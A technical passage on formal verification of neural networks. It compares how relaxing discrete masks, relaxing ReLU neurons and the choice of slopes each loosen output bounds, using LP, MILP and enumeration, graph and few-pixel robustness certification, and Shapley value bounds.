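ReLU(s − 0.5) ≥ 0.5s,  ReLU(0.5 − s) ≥ 0.5 − 0.5s.

Adding them gives A ≥ 0.5, which is exact. Both inequalities are false at s = 0.5, so a method that must be sound over the box cannot use them. The same idea gives 0.25s ≤ B ≤ 0.5 + 0.25s at the masks, which yields the exact range [0, 1], whereas the best linear bounds over the box are −0.125 and 1.125. Keeping the masks discrete can therefore tighten the bounds even on a network whose mask relaxation gap is zero, because it also shrinks the region that each neuron's relaxation must cover.

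Drawing such lines is hard in general because the tool must find the pre-activation values closest to zero on each side that the masks can produce. This is a version of the subset-sum problem, which is NP-hard. The benefit also tends to shrink as a neuron uses more features. The pre-activation of a neuron with 20 different weights can take about a million values, and if some are very close to zero on both sides, the line hardly differs from one that holds over the whole interval.

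### Binary attributes in graphs

*Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) covers a discrete set of inputs with a limit on changes. A graph convolutional network classifies each node of a graph from its own attributes and those of nearby nodes. The attributes are binary, such as whether a document contains a given word. An attacker may flip at most q attributes of any one node and at most Q in total. The small boxes common in image verification don't help here, because a box that lets each attribute move by less than 1 contains no binary input except the original.

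Zügner and Günnemann let each attribute take any value from 0 to 1 and limit the total change to q per node and Q overall. Because these limits are nested, every corner of the relaxed set is binary, so the set is the convex hull of the allowed inputs. They then replace each unstable ReLU with its triangle relaxation and use the dual of the resulting linear program. The dual has one slope per unstable neuron.

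With the slopes fixed, the bound is linear in the attributes, so the worst input is easy to find. For each attribute, the method computes how much flipping it would lower the bound. It keeps the q largest reductions for each node, then the Q largest of those, and flips the corresponding attributes. The input it finds is always binary, consistent with the corner argument.

From this, Zügner and Günnemann conclude that the linear program has the same minimum over binary attributes as over the relaxed set, so relaxing the attributes would not loosen the bound. Network A is a counterexample. Suppose a graph has a single node with two attributes, both initially 0, the attacker may flip both, and the margin is network A's output. With binary attributes, the triangles allow no output below 0.5. At (0.5, 0), they allow both neurons to output 0, so the minimum over the relaxed set is 0.

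The error is in the step from the linear bound to the linear program. At the best slopes, the linear bound on network A is the constant 0, so every mask minimises it. But the triangles don't allow an output of 0 at any mask. So a binary input can minimise the linear bound without being part of any solution to the linear program. Their argument still proves that each fixed-slope bound has a binary minimiser, and the certificates remain sound.

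Their experiments suggest the gap is nevertheless often zero. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 32 neurons per node on three datasets, Cora-ML, Citeseer and PubMed, and set q to 1% of the number of attributes. For each node, they compared the bound with the exact network's output on the binary input the method had found, the same test Zhu and colleagues use. With optimised slopes, the difference was 0 for most nodes, so the mask relaxation gap, the convex relaxation gap and the slope gap must all be zero for those nodes.

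For the remaining nodes, a positive difference could come from any of the three gaps, or from a worse binary input that the method missed. For any Q, at most 30% of nodes had neither a proof of robustness nor a successful attack. The conditions are also fairly mild, since the networks are shallow and the attacker can change only a small fraction of the attributes, whereas masking lets every feature change at once.

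Using Fast-Lin's fixed slopes instead made little difference on Cora-ML and Citeseer, where the largest Q for which the method could prove a node robust fell by an average of 0.54 and 0.18, respectively. On PubMed, it fell by an average of 2.3.

### Few-pixel changes

In a few-pixel attack, the attacker may change at most t pixels of an image but can give each of them any allowed value. The set of possible images isn't convex. For example, when t = 1, the average of an image with only the first pixel changed and one with only the second changed has two changed pixels, which is more than the attack allows.

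Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen describe the convex hull of this set exactly. For each pixel, let δᵢ be its distance from its original value, as a fraction of the distance to its limit in that direction. The hull consists of the images in the box for which the δᵢ add up to at most t. Every image that changes at most t pixels satisfies this condition. Conversely, every corner of the region changes at most t pixels, because each pixel at a corner is either unchanged or at its limit. If two pixels were partway to their limits, one could move forward while the other moved back by the same fraction, so the image would not be a corner. If only one pixel were partway, the sum would not be a whole number, so it would be below t and that pixel could move either way. For masks that start with every feature off, δᵢ is mᵢ, and the condition for t = 1 gives the triangle m₁ + m₂ ≤ 1.

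Suppose a tool has a linear lower bound w·y and the original image is x. Let dᵢ be the most that pixel i can lower the bound by moving to one of its limits. The minimum depends on the input set:

- over the few-pixel set or its hull, w·x minus the sum of the t largest dᵢ;
- over the box, w·x minus the sum of all the dᵢ.

The corner argument shows that the first minimum, which Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen call the top-t bound, is exact. Going from the hull to the box lowers the minimum of this one linear function by the sum of all the dᵢ outside the top t. Earlier researchers had used the top-t sum for single-channel images with pixel values from 0 to 1. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen extend it to any box and to colour images, where they sum each pixel's contribution over its channels.

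In one example, three pixels range from −1 to 1, the input is x = (−0.3, 0, 0.65), at most t = 2 pixels can change, and a neuron computes 2y₁ − 3y₂ + 7y₃. The neuron's value at x is 3.95, and changing the pixels can lower it by at most 1.4, 3 and 11.55 respectively. The lower bound is −12 over the box, which allows all three decreases, and −10.6 over the hull, which allows only the two largest in full. After the remaining layers of this small network, the output's lower bound is −1 with the box and 0.05 with the hull, so only the hull bound proves that the output is never negative.

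A third option is to drop the box and keep only the condition that the δᵢ add up to at most t. With 20 pixels and t = 2, the hull fills about 4 × 10⁻¹³ of the box, and this looser region is 0.002% larger than the hull. But the looser region can give much worse bounds, because a single pixel can move t times its limit. In the example above, the neuron's lower bound becomes 3.95 − 2 × 11.55 = −19.15, which is worse than the box's. Volume is therefore a poor guide to slack, because the bound on a linear function depends only on how far the set extends in one direction.

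Even the exact hull is often not enough to prove robustness. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen ran top-t bounds on the first 100 test images of several datasets, with t = 1 and every pixel open to attack. They used the exact verifier Calzone to count the images that are actually robust. "PGD" marks networks trained on PGD attacks.

| Dataset and network | Correctly classified | Robust | Proved by top-t bounds |
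|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 layers of 200, PGD | 99 | 97 | 94 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 98 | 95 | 36 |
| MNIST, small convolutional, PGD | 94 | 93 | 57 |
| MNIST, medium convolutional, PGD | 99 | 94 | 43 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 97 | 94 | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, small convolutional, PGD | 83 | 75 | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, medium convolutional, PGD | 86 | 83 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional, PGD | 70 | 61 | 0 |

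The method could not prove any of these images robust with the box, because the box contains every possible image. The failures that remain with the hull have at least two possible causes. For an MNIST image with t = 1, the hull contains images in which all 784 pixels have moved 1/784 of the way to their limits, and the network might misclassify some of these even if it is robust to every one-pixel change. The relaxation of the neurons also loosens the bounds, and the counts do not show how much each cause contributes.

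The top-t bound is more useful inside CoVerD, an exact verifier for few-pixel attacks. For t = 3, an MNIST image has about 80 million sets of t pixels. Instead of checking each one separately, CoVerD chooses larger sets of up to 200 pixels that together cover them all, and tries to prove robustness for each larger set. If a proof fails, it divides that set into smaller ones. CoVerD originally used a box for each set, which allows all of its pixels to change at once. Top-t bounds allow only t of them to change, so CoVerD can prove robustness for larger sets and needs fewer of them.

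On CoVerD's hardest benchmarks, which use the largest t tested for each network, this change made the verifier 1.24 to 7.07 times faster, with a geometric mean of 3.16. These figures exclude images on which the original CoVerD ran out of time in all three runs. The modified version was sometimes slower, but only on problems that both versions solved within minutes.

### A ball replaced by a box

Replacing a convex set with a box can loosen the bounds a lot, even when nothing is discrete. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies perturbations in an ℓ₂ ball, which contains every input within straight-line distance ρ of the original. The ball is already convex, so it doesn't need to be replaced by its convex hull. But CROWN builds its lines from a separate interval for each neuron, and for the first layer of ReLUs this amounts to replacing the ball with the box around it. In n dimensions,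 the corners of that box are √n times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball.

CROWN does use the ball in its last step, when it turns the linear function into a number. A small calculation shows why this is too late. Let the network be the sum of ReLU(xᵢ) over 100 inputs, and let the ball have radius 1 around zero. The true maximum is 10, when every xᵢ is 0.1. Each xᵢ lies between −1 and 1, so the upper line for each ReLU is ½xᵢ + ½, and these add up to

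½(x₁ + … + x₁₀₀) + 50.

This function's maximum over the box is 100. Its maximum over the ball is 55, because the sum in brackets is at most 10 there. Evaluating the bound over the right set removes half of the slack, but the constant 50 remains because it comes from lines that hold over the whole box.

SDP-CROWN keeps the slopes and replaces the constant with one that only has to be valid over the ball. The formula comes from semidefinite programming. For a layer of ReLUs and a ball around zero, it is

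c·ReLU(x) ≥ g·x − ½(λρ² + Σφᵢ²/λ), where φᵢ = min(cᵢ − gᵢ, gᵢ, 0).

The vector c holds the weights on the ReLU outputs, and g holds the slopes of the linear bound. The inequality holds for every λ > 0, so a tool can optimise λ together with the slopes. To bound the example from above, we set every cᵢ to −1 and every gᵢ to −½, so every φᵢ is −½. The best λ is 5, which reduces the constant from 50 to 5. The upper bound is then 5 + 5 = 10, which is exact. Chiu and colleagues prove that for a ball around zero, their constant can be up to √n times tighter than the usual one, and the example reaches that factor.

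SDP-CROWN adds one parameter per layer, whereas a full semidefinite program needs about n² for a layer of n neurons. Chiu and colleagues tested it on a CIFAR-10 network with about 65,000 neurons. α-CROWN proved 2.5% of the images robust, and SDP-CROWN proved 63.5%. Two stronger versions of α-CROWN, which also use branch and bound, reached 5% and 6%. A very crude method, which multiplies together the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a distance, reached 47.5%. SDP-CROWN is α-CROWN with the new constants, so most of the difference between 2.5% and 63.5% must come from α-CROWN building its lines for a box instead of a ball.

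### Questions that are continuous from the start

The mask relaxation gap exists only if the original question is about a discrete set. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, make a similar distinction between ways of altering an image. Shifting an image by whole pixels, or covering part of it with a square patch, has finitely many possible results, so they run the network on each one, which is exact and needs no relaxation. But the number of cases multiplies when an attacker can combine several kinds of change, much as the number of masks doubles with each added feature.

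Unlike a discrete mask, a rotation angle can be any real number. Testing even a million angles between 0° and 90° proves nothing about the untested angles. A bound over a continuous interval covers exactly the angles the user is asking about, so no looseness comes from replacing a discrete set with a continuous one.

Using a box instead of the convex hull of the inputs can still loosen the bounds. For example, a box around the pixel values of all the rotated images also contains many images that no rotation produces. Mohapatra and colleagues avoid this by adding layers that compute the altered image from the angle or colour change, so that the verifier starts from an interval for that one parameter. In their experiments, this let them certify changes about 100 to 1,000 times larger than the same verifiers could from boxes of pixel values. Folding a mask into the first layer works in the same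 way.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) states guarantees over continuous sets for circuits, the parts of a network that researchers believe produce a particular behaviour. Researchers usually test a circuit by replacing all activations outside it with fixed values, such as zero or an average, and checking on sample inputs that the output stays close to the full network's. Hadad and colleagues require closeness for every input in a continuous neighbourhood of the samples. They run the network and the circuit side by side on a shared input and use a verifier to bound the difference between their outputs. The guarantee is false if that difference is too large at a point between two samples, whereas a large difference at a half-mask does not show that the difference is large at any real mask.

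Choosing a circuit is also discrete, since each component is either in or out. Hadad and colleagues keep that choice discrete. Their basic algorithm starts with the whole network, tries removing one component at a time, and keeps each removal if the verifier can still prove the guarantee. Each query therefore concerns a circuit with no partly included components. One pass takes one query per component, but it doesn't necessarily find the smallest circuit.

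On four image datasets, circuits chosen by sampling met the continuous guarantee in only 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, while those chosen with the verifier always met it and were slightly larger on average. Using the verifier raised the average time on MNIST from 0.31 seconds to about ten minutes. The verification queries still involve unstable neurons, so the convex relaxation gap and the slope gap remain, and a loose bound can make the algorithm keep a component it could safely have removed.

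## Measuring each source with enumeration and MILP

A few lines of algebra give the true ranges of networks A and B. For larger networks, two exact methods can compute the true range. Enumeration runs the network on every mask. Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) solves a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers.

### Enumerating the masks

Enumeration loops over all 2ⁿ masks, evaluates v(m) at each, and keeps the smallest and largest values. These give the discrete range, up to rounding error. The times below assume a round figure of 100,000 network evaluations per second, though the actual rate depends on the network and the hardware.

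| Features | Masks | Time with 1 baseline | Time with 100 baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.01 seconds | 1 second |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 10 seconds | 17 minutes |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 3 hours | 12 days |

At this rate, enumerating the masks for the 64 patches in Boetius and colleagues' image experiment would take about six million years. Limiting the number of changed features greatly reduces the number of masks. If at most three of 30 features may be off, there are only 4,526. Visiting the masks in an order where each differs from the last in a single entry (a Gray code) also saves computation, because the first layer's pre-activations then change by one column of weights and don't require another full matrix multiplication. The later layers still need a full computation for every mask.

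Enumeration can't give the continuous range, because there are infinitely many points between the masks.

### Writing the network as a MILP

To set up the program, fold the mask into the first layer and compute sound limits l and u for every pre-activation over the box. The program has the same variables and constraints as the linear program behind the LP bound, except that it replaces the triangles. Each unstable neuron, with pre-activation z and output h, gets one more variable, a, which is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is not, and four inequalities:

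h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h ≤ u·a,  h ≤ z − l(1 − a).

If a = 1, the second and fourth inequalities give h = z, and the first then requires z ≥ 0. If a = 0, the first and third give h = 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. The program therefore allows exactly the computations the network can perform. These inequalities are called the big-M encoding, after the large constants M that people use for −l and u when they have no better limits. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2019) applied MILP to image classifiers, and *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (Liao, Genest and colleagues, 2025) attributes the four inequalities to that paper.

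For the upper side of network B, the program maximises p − q subject to

p ≥ 0,  p ≥ s − 0.5,  p ≤ 1.5a₁,  p ≤ s − 0.5 + 0.5(1 − a₁),
q ≥ 0,  q ≥ s − 1.5,  q ≤ 0.5a₂,  q ≤ s − 1.5 + 1.5(1 − a₂),

where s = m₁ + m₂. If m₁ and m₂ can be any numbers from 0 to 1, the solver returns the continuous maximum. If they must be 0 or 1, it returns the discrete maximum, which is how to get that number when n is too large for enumeration. Minimising p − q gives the other end of each range.

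If a₁ and a₂ can take any value from 0 to 1, the program becomes an ordinary linear program. Liao and colleagues give a short proof that this relaxation is the same as the triangle relaxation. For a given z, the upper limit on h is the smaller of u·a, which rises with a, and z − l(1 − a), which falls with a because l is negative. The limit is highest where the two are equal, at a = (z − l)/(u − l). Its value there is u(z − l)/(u − l), which is the top edge of the triangle.

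The relaxed program gives the LP bound for triangles whose l and u equal the big-M constants. With constants of −10 and 10 for both neurons of network B, the MILP still returns 1, but its relaxation returns 5.5 instead of 1.125. The difference between 5.5 and 1 therefore mostly reflects the choice of constants and should not be reported as the convex relaxation gap. Constants that are too tight are worse, because they make the MILP itself return a wrong answer. Setting u = 1 for the neuron ReLU(s − 0.5) silently excludes every s above 1.5, so the MILP returns 1 instead of 1.5 as network A's maximum over the box.

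Whether the relaxation matches the triangle also depends on the encoding. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2019) presents another exact encoding of a ReLU, which also uses a single 0/1 variable but may need exponentially many inequalities. Its relaxation is the tightest convex relaxation of one neuron over all its inputs, so it can give tighter bounds than the triangle.

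### Choosing the pre-activation limits

In deeper networks, optimisation-based bound tightening can find better limits by using the program itself. Working through the layers in order, it maximises and minimises each neuron's pre-activation in a program that contains only the earlier layers, and the results become l and u for that neuron. The limits are exact if each a must be 0 or 1. Relaxing that requirement makes them looser but usually much faster to compute.

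*Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks* (Badilla, Goycoolea and colleagues, 2023) compares relaxed limits with exact ones on 96 MNIST networks trained with a penalty on large weights. The relaxed limits were close to the exact ones in most networks. In the worst case, a relaxed limit was twice the exact one, in a network with ten layers of 100 neurons. The relative difference grew exponentially from layer to layer.

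In *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening*, Sosnin and Tsay (2024) measured the width of the output bounds for networks that imitate a controller with four inputs. They trained 100 networks with six layers of 10 neurons each and 100 with a single layer of 60. The table gives average widths.

| Method | Six layers of 10 | One layer of 60 |
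|---|---|---|
| IBP | 130.29 | 32.56 |
| CROWN | 51.64 | 30.83 |
| α-CROWN, 20 rounds | 36.53 | 30.35 |
| LP with triangles | 33.37 | 30.35 |
| LP with each neuron's inputs in four groups | 26.52 | 28.76 |
| Exact MILP | 22.78 | 28.76 |

On the deep networks, IBP's interval is nearly six times as wide as the true range, and the LP's is 46% wider than the true range. On the shallow networks, even IBP's is only 13% wider. Sosnin and Tsay note that α-CROWN would match the LP if its search ran to the end, so better slopes would remove the difference of 3.16 between them on the deep networks.

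The method with four groups splits each neuron's weighted sum into four parts and relaxes the neuron as a function of those parts. Because the networks have four inputs, this is the tightest convex relaxation of each neuron in the first layer. On the shallow networks, it removed all the remaining slack, to two decimal places. Relaxing neurons separately therefore caused almost none of the slack in those networks, whereas it causes all of the slack in network B.

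A similar comparison separates the effect of loose limits from that of the triangles. For the extended network ReLU(B + 0.25), whose true maximum is 1.25, the LP bound fell from about 1.42 with IBP's limits to 1.375 with limits from optimised slopes. Loose limits therefore add 0.047 to the bound, and the triangles add 0.125.

### Relaxing the masks, the neurons or both

The program has two independent settings. The masks can be binary or continuous, and the ReLUs can be exact or relaxed. This gives four programs for each side of the range, all with the same limits. For the upper side of network B, the answers are:

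| Upper side of network B | Exact ReLUs | Relaxed ReLUs |
|---|---|---|
| Binary masks | 1 | 1 |
| Continuous masks | 1 | 1.125 |

With binary masks and relaxed ReLUs, s can only be 0, 1 or 2, where the triangles allow p − q to reach 0, 0.75 and 1 respectively. The excess occurs at s = 1.5, which no binary mask produces. Relaxing only the masks or only the neurons therefore leaves the upper bound unchanged, but relaxing both raises it by 0.125. If the two are relaxed one at a time, the 0.125 is attributed to whichever is relaxed second. The lower bound follows the same pattern, with −0.125 when both are relaxed and 0 in the other three cases.

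On the lower side of network A, the order makes no difference:

| Lower side of network A | Exact ReLUs | Relaxed ReLUs |
|---|---|---|
| Binary masks | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Continuous masks | 0 | 0 |

Relaxing the masks lowers the minimum by 0.5 whether or not the ReLUs are exact, and relaxing the ReLUs never changes it.

The two relaxations can also overlap, so that each looks more harmful alone than it does after the other. The network

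ReLU(s) − 2ReLU(s − 0.5) + ReLU(s − 1)

rises to 0.5 at s = 0.5, falls back to 0 at s = 1 and stays there. Its maximum is 0 over the masks. Relaxing only the masks raises this to 0.5, relaxing only the ReLUs also raises it to 0.5, and relaxing both raises it to 0.75. Whichever relaxation comes first gets 0.5 of the blame and the other gets 0.25.

It is therefore best to report three numbers: how much the bound loosens when only the masks are relaxed, how much it loosens when only the neurons are relaxed, and the total loosening minus both. For the upper side of network B, they are 0, 0 and 0.125. For the network above, they are 0.5, 0.5 and −0.25. Averaging each relaxation's contribution over both orders gives just two numbers, which are 0.0625 each for network B. This average is the Shapley value again, with the two relaxations in place of features. The mask relaxation gap and the convex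 relaxation gap, as defined earlier, are always measured by relaxing the masks first.

All four programs must use limits that hold over the whole box, although limits that only have to hold at the masks can be tighter. *Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening* (Hojny, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea for graph networks, where an attacker may add or remove a limited number of edges. In its six-node example, accounting for the budget of three changes narrows one neuron's limits from [−9, 9] to [−4, 9]. Such limits are sound in an exact program with binary variables and make it faster. But if the programs with binary masks used them while those with continuous masks used box limits, the triangles would change along with the masks, and the comparison could not separate the two effects.

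The next table collects all the bounds for networks A and B.

| Masks | ReLUs | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | Exact (discrete range) | [0.5, 1.5] | [0, 1] |
| Binary | Triangles | [0.5, 1.5] | [0, 1] |
| Continuous | Exact (continuous range) | [0, 1.5] | [0, 1] |
| Continuous | Triangles (LP bound), or best slopes | [0, 1.5] | [−0.125, 1.125] |
| Continuous | Lower lines of slope 0 | [0, 1.5] | [−0.5, 1.5] |
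| Continuous | Fast-Lin | [−0.25, 1.5] | [−0.375, 1.375] |
| Continuous | CROWN's adaptive rule | [−0.5, 1.5] | [−0.5, 1.5] |
| Continuous | IBP | [0, 2] | [−0.5, 1.5] |
| Continuous | Tighter of IBP and CROWN on each side | [0, 1.5] | [−0.5, 1.5] |

### Absolute slack, ratios and shares

Absolute slack has the same units as the output, so one can compare it directly with the distance to a threshold, and the gaps on each side add up to the total. But it depends on the output's scale, which makes it a poor way to compare networks. For example, multiplying the output weights by 10 makes every slack 10 times larger without making any method worse.

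Relative width is the computed width divided by the true width, the inverse of propagation tightness. Rescaling the output or adding a constant to it doesn't change this ratio. On network B, it is 2 for CROWN and 1.25 for the LP. But the ratio combines the slack in the lower and upper bounds, and it has no finite value if the true range is a single point. For example, network A always outputs 0.5 when at most one feature is on, so any slack makes the ratio infinite.

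Measuring a bound's error relative to the exact bound is even less reliable. Badilla and colleagues divide the difference between the relaxed and exact bounds by the absolute value of the exact bound, plus 10⁻¹⁰ to avoid dividing by zero. For network B, the LP upper bound's error is then 0.125/1, or 12.5%. The LP lower bound is also off by 0.125, but the exact value is 0, so the ratio is 1.25 billion. Adding 1 to the network's output would reduce that ratio to 12.5% without changing the difference between the bounds.

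Ratios can also become very large in real experiments. Sosnin and Tsay followed their controlled system over four time steps and bounded its final state. For the six-layer networks, the average relaxation gap was 2,217,424% with IBP's limits, 5,016% with LP limits and 40% with exact ones. A good controller brings the system back towards its set point, so the true range shrinks at each step while the computed bounds keep widening. The IBP figure may therefore reflect a small denominator as much as a large error.

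Each gap's share of the total slack is that gap divided by the sum of the gaps on the same side. A developer can use the shares to decide which part to improve. On the lower side of network B, CROWN's slack of 0.5 is 75% slope gap and 25% convex relaxation gap. On the lower side of network A, CROWN's slack relative to the masks is 1, half from the masks and half from the slopes. The upper side of network A has no slack, so the shares there are undefined.

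Averaging shares over many inputs can mislead. Suppose one input has a slack of 10, of which masks cause 10%, and another has a slack of 0.1, of which masks cause 90%. The average share is 50%, but masks cause only 11% of the total slack. Developers usually need the 11% figure, which is the slack caused by masks summed over all inputs, divided by the total slack.

### Where the measurements can go wrong

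When a MILP solver runs out of time while computing a maximum, it returns the best value it has found and an upper limit that it has proved. Suppose the discrete maximum is 0.8, the LP bound is 1.5, and the solver stops with the continuous maximum somewhere between 0.9 and 1.3. The mask relaxation gap is then between 0.1 and 0.5, and the convex relaxation gap is between 0.2 and 0.6, with the two adding up to 0.7. Reporting the best value found as the maximum would give the smallest possible mask relaxation gap, 0.1, and the largest possible convex relaxation gap, 0.6. Only the proved limit is sound as a pre-activation limit, which is why Badilla and colleagues use it when their solver stops early. Dropping unfinished cases biases the sample toward easier problems.

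Sampling random masks only finds values inside the true range, so the sampled maximum may be too low and the measured slack too large. With 30 features, a million random masks cover less than 0.1% of the possibilities. Gradient searches over the box have the same bias. On network B, a search starting at (0.1, 0.1) never moves because the output is flat there, so it returns a maximum of 0 instead of 1. Tjeng and colleagues found more adversarial examples with MILP than with a strong gradient attack for every network and training method they tried.

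Solvers work in floating-point arithmetic and accept constraint violations within a small tolerance, but large big-M constants magnify these violations. If u is a million and the solver accepts a = 0.000001 as zero, the inequality h ≤ u·a lets a neuron that should be off output 1.

Solver errors occur in practice. Hojny and colleagues ran the same problems through two solvers, SCIP and Gurobi, and found that Gurobi reported some of them as infeasible although SCIP had found a solution. The cause was a small bug, which Gurobi's developers have since fixed. To work around it, Hojny and colleagues loosened one constraint by 10⁻¹¹, but Gurobi then often returned solutions that violated constraints by more than the tolerance of 10⁻⁶. They excluded every problem with inconsistent results, which removed 291 of the 1,880 problems for the weakest attacks on the MUTAG dataset.

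Many mistakes can be caught by running the real network on the solver's mask, rounded to exact zeros and ones if it should be binary, and comparing the outputs. This confirms that the value the solver found is achievable, but not that it is the maximum. Across the four programs, the discrete maximum should be no higher than either middle value, and the LP bound should be no lower than either. A gap smaller than the solver's tolerance should count as zero.

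### What exact methods can handle

Most published results answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the smallest margin is positive. This is easier than finding the exact range, because the solver can stop as soon as it finds a negative margin or proves a positive lower bound. Most of the input sets are also small boxes. Liao and colleagues expect almost every ReLU to be unstable when the inputs can vary widely, as they can on a mask box. The network sizes below therefore overestimate what is feasible when measuring exact ranges over masks.

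Tjeng and colleagues reported in 2019 that their MILP verifier was two to three orders of magnitude faster than earlier exact methods. Its encoding can still be too slow for some small networks. Liao and colleagues ran a full MILP with a limit of 10,000 seconds on an MNIST classifier with five layers of 100 neurons. It proved 40% of the images robust, taking 6,100 seconds per image on average. Attacks had shown that only 10% were not robust, so half remained undecided.

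Tighter limits speed up the solver, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. In Sosnin and Tsay's four-step problem with six-layer networks, the average solving time was 996 seconds with IBP's limits, 423 with LP limits and 5.7 with exact limits. These averages cover only the problems that every method solved within an hour. The solver finished 76 of the 100 problems with IBP's limits, 86 with LP limits and all 100 with exact limits. But the exact limits took an average of 1,126 seconds to compute, against 9 for the LP limits, so they are worth computing mainly when they can be reused for many questions about the same network. In Badilla and colleagues' tests, the solver finished the most problems with exact limits. The LP limits did better at bringing problems to within 1% of the optimum, and took much less time to compute.

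Partial MILP keeps a few ReLUs exact and relaxes the rest. To choose which to keep exact, Liao and colleagues first solve the linear program. They then score each neuron in the last hidden layer by multiplying its output weight by the difference between h in the solution and the true ReLU(z). For the upper bound of network B, the solution has p = 1.125 where the true value is 1, so that neuron scores 0.125. The other neuron has the correct value, q = 0, and scores 0. Making only the first neuron exact lowers the upper bound to 1. For the lower bound, the other neuron matters, so each bound needs its own choice. Liao and colleagues extend the score to neurons one layer further back and prove that it is never smaller than the real improvement from making that neuron exact.

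They apply this to every neuron in turn, layer by layer, so that each program is small and its results tighten the limits for the next layer. For the network with five layers of 100, they keep at least 48 ReLUs exact when bounding the second layer, 21 for the third and 14 for the output. The time grows quickly with the number of exact ReLUs. In one test on the third layer, going from 0 to 23 narrowed the average interval by 38% but raised the time from 2.6 to 70 seconds.

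The full verifier, Hybrid MILP, first runs α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier that adds branch and bound to α-CROWN, for 10 or 30 seconds. It then uses partial MILP on the images that α,β-CROWN left undecided. The table shows the share of 100 test images that remained undecided and the average time per image. When run alone, α,β-CROWN had a limit of 2,000 seconds.

| Network | ReLUs | α,β-CROWN | Hybrid MILP |
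|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 layers of 100 | 500 | 50% (1,026 s) | 13% (46 s) |
| MNIST, 5 layers of 200 | 1,000 | 46% (930 s) | 8% (71 s) |
| MNIST, 8 layers of 100 | 800 | 58% (1,163 s) | 15% (61 s) |
| MNIST, 8 layers of 200 | 1,600 | 54% (1,083 s) | 8% (78 s) |
| MNIST, 6 layers of 500 | 3,000 | 50% (1,002 s) | 10% (402 s) |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 16,634 | 20% (373 s) | 11% (417 s) |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 107,496 | 0% (2 s) | 0% (2 s) |

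The number of ReLUs is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The ResNet is by far the largest network, but its developers trained it to be easy to verify, and it classifies only 29% of the images correctly. Hybrid MILP is also inexact, since it leaves most ReLUs relaxed, but it does better than a full MILP because it finishes. Liao and colleagues found that, on the convolutional network, partial MILP gave tighter bounds than a full MILP stopped after any reasonable time, and was more than ten times faster.

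Graph networks are closer to masks, because each edge that an attacker may add or remove is a 0/1 variable. This variable multiplies the neighbouring node's hidden features, which themselves vary, so one can't fold it into the first layer as one can with a feature mask. Hojny and colleagues replace each product y = a·x, where x lies between l and u, with

l·a ≤ y ≤ u·a,  x − u(1 − a) ≤ y ≤ x − l(1 − a).

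These inequalities are exact for a = 0 and a = 1. At a = 0.5 and x = 0.5, with x bounded between 0 and 1, they allow any y from 0 to 0.5, although the product ax is 0.25. Relaxing an edge therefore loosens the program in two ways, by allowing fractional values of a and by no longer forcing y to equal ax at those values.

The tests used networks with three message-passing layers on ENZYMES, a set of 600 molecular graphs with an average of 33 nodes and 124 edges. The table shows the share of problems still undecided after two hours. Attack strength sets how many edges the attacker may change at the best-connected nodes. "Tightened" means the bounds take the attacker's budget into account.

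| Attack strength | Problems | SCIP, basic limits | SCIP, tightened | Gurobi, tightened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,915 | 5.7% | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 5,855 | 29.1% | 15.0% | 5.7% |
| 4 | 5,901 | 49.1% | 32.0% | 10.4% |

On 44 robust graphs from MUTAG, computing tighter limits by linear programming took an average of 6,045 seconds and reduced SCIP's solving time only from 336 to 332 seconds. Each problem also considers only one rival class, so a positive answer is weaker than a proof of full robustness.

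*Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska, 2025) presents GNNev, a verifier that encodes the network one layer at a time, starting with the last. It first lets the last layer's inputs take any values within their bounds. If no attack exists, the network is robust and GNNev stops. Otherwise it adds the previous layer and tries again, until it has encoded the whole network and the answer is exact. On three-layer networks with up to two edge deletions, GNNev solved every node of the citation graph Cora within 40 seconds and every node of CiteSeer within 120 seconds, while Hojny and colleagues' verifier left five CiteSeer nodes unsolved with a 300-second limit. The method helps less on whole-graph problems because every node contributes to the output, so GNNev can postpone encoding layers but not nodes. On ENZYMES, GNNev was faster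 on 54.8% of the problems that could be solved within the time limit.

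## An experiment that separates the two sources in Shapley value bounds

Boetius and colleagues used both exact methods, enumeration and MILP, to find out why the bounds in their tool, VeriSHAP, are loose. VeriSHAP computes guaranteed limits on Shapley values from bounds on the value v(m) over the mask box.

### What a Shapley value is

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are features and the payoff is the network's output. A set of features that keep their original values is called a coalition, so each mask describes one coalition. When feature i joins a coalition S, the value changes by

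Δᵢ(S) = v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S),

which is the feature's contribution to S. Its Shapley value is a weighted average of these contributions:

φᵢ = Σ λ(|S|) · Δᵢ(S), where λ(k) = 1/(n · C(n − 1, k)).

The sum runs over all coalitions without feature i, and C(n − 1, k) is the number of such coalitions with k members. Each coalition size gets a total weight of 1/n, which the coalitions of that size share equally.

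In network A, feature 1 contributes 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 when it joins the empty coalition and 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 when it joins feature 2. Both contributions have weight ½, so φ₁ = 0.5. In network B, both contributions are 0.5, so φ₁ is again 0.5.

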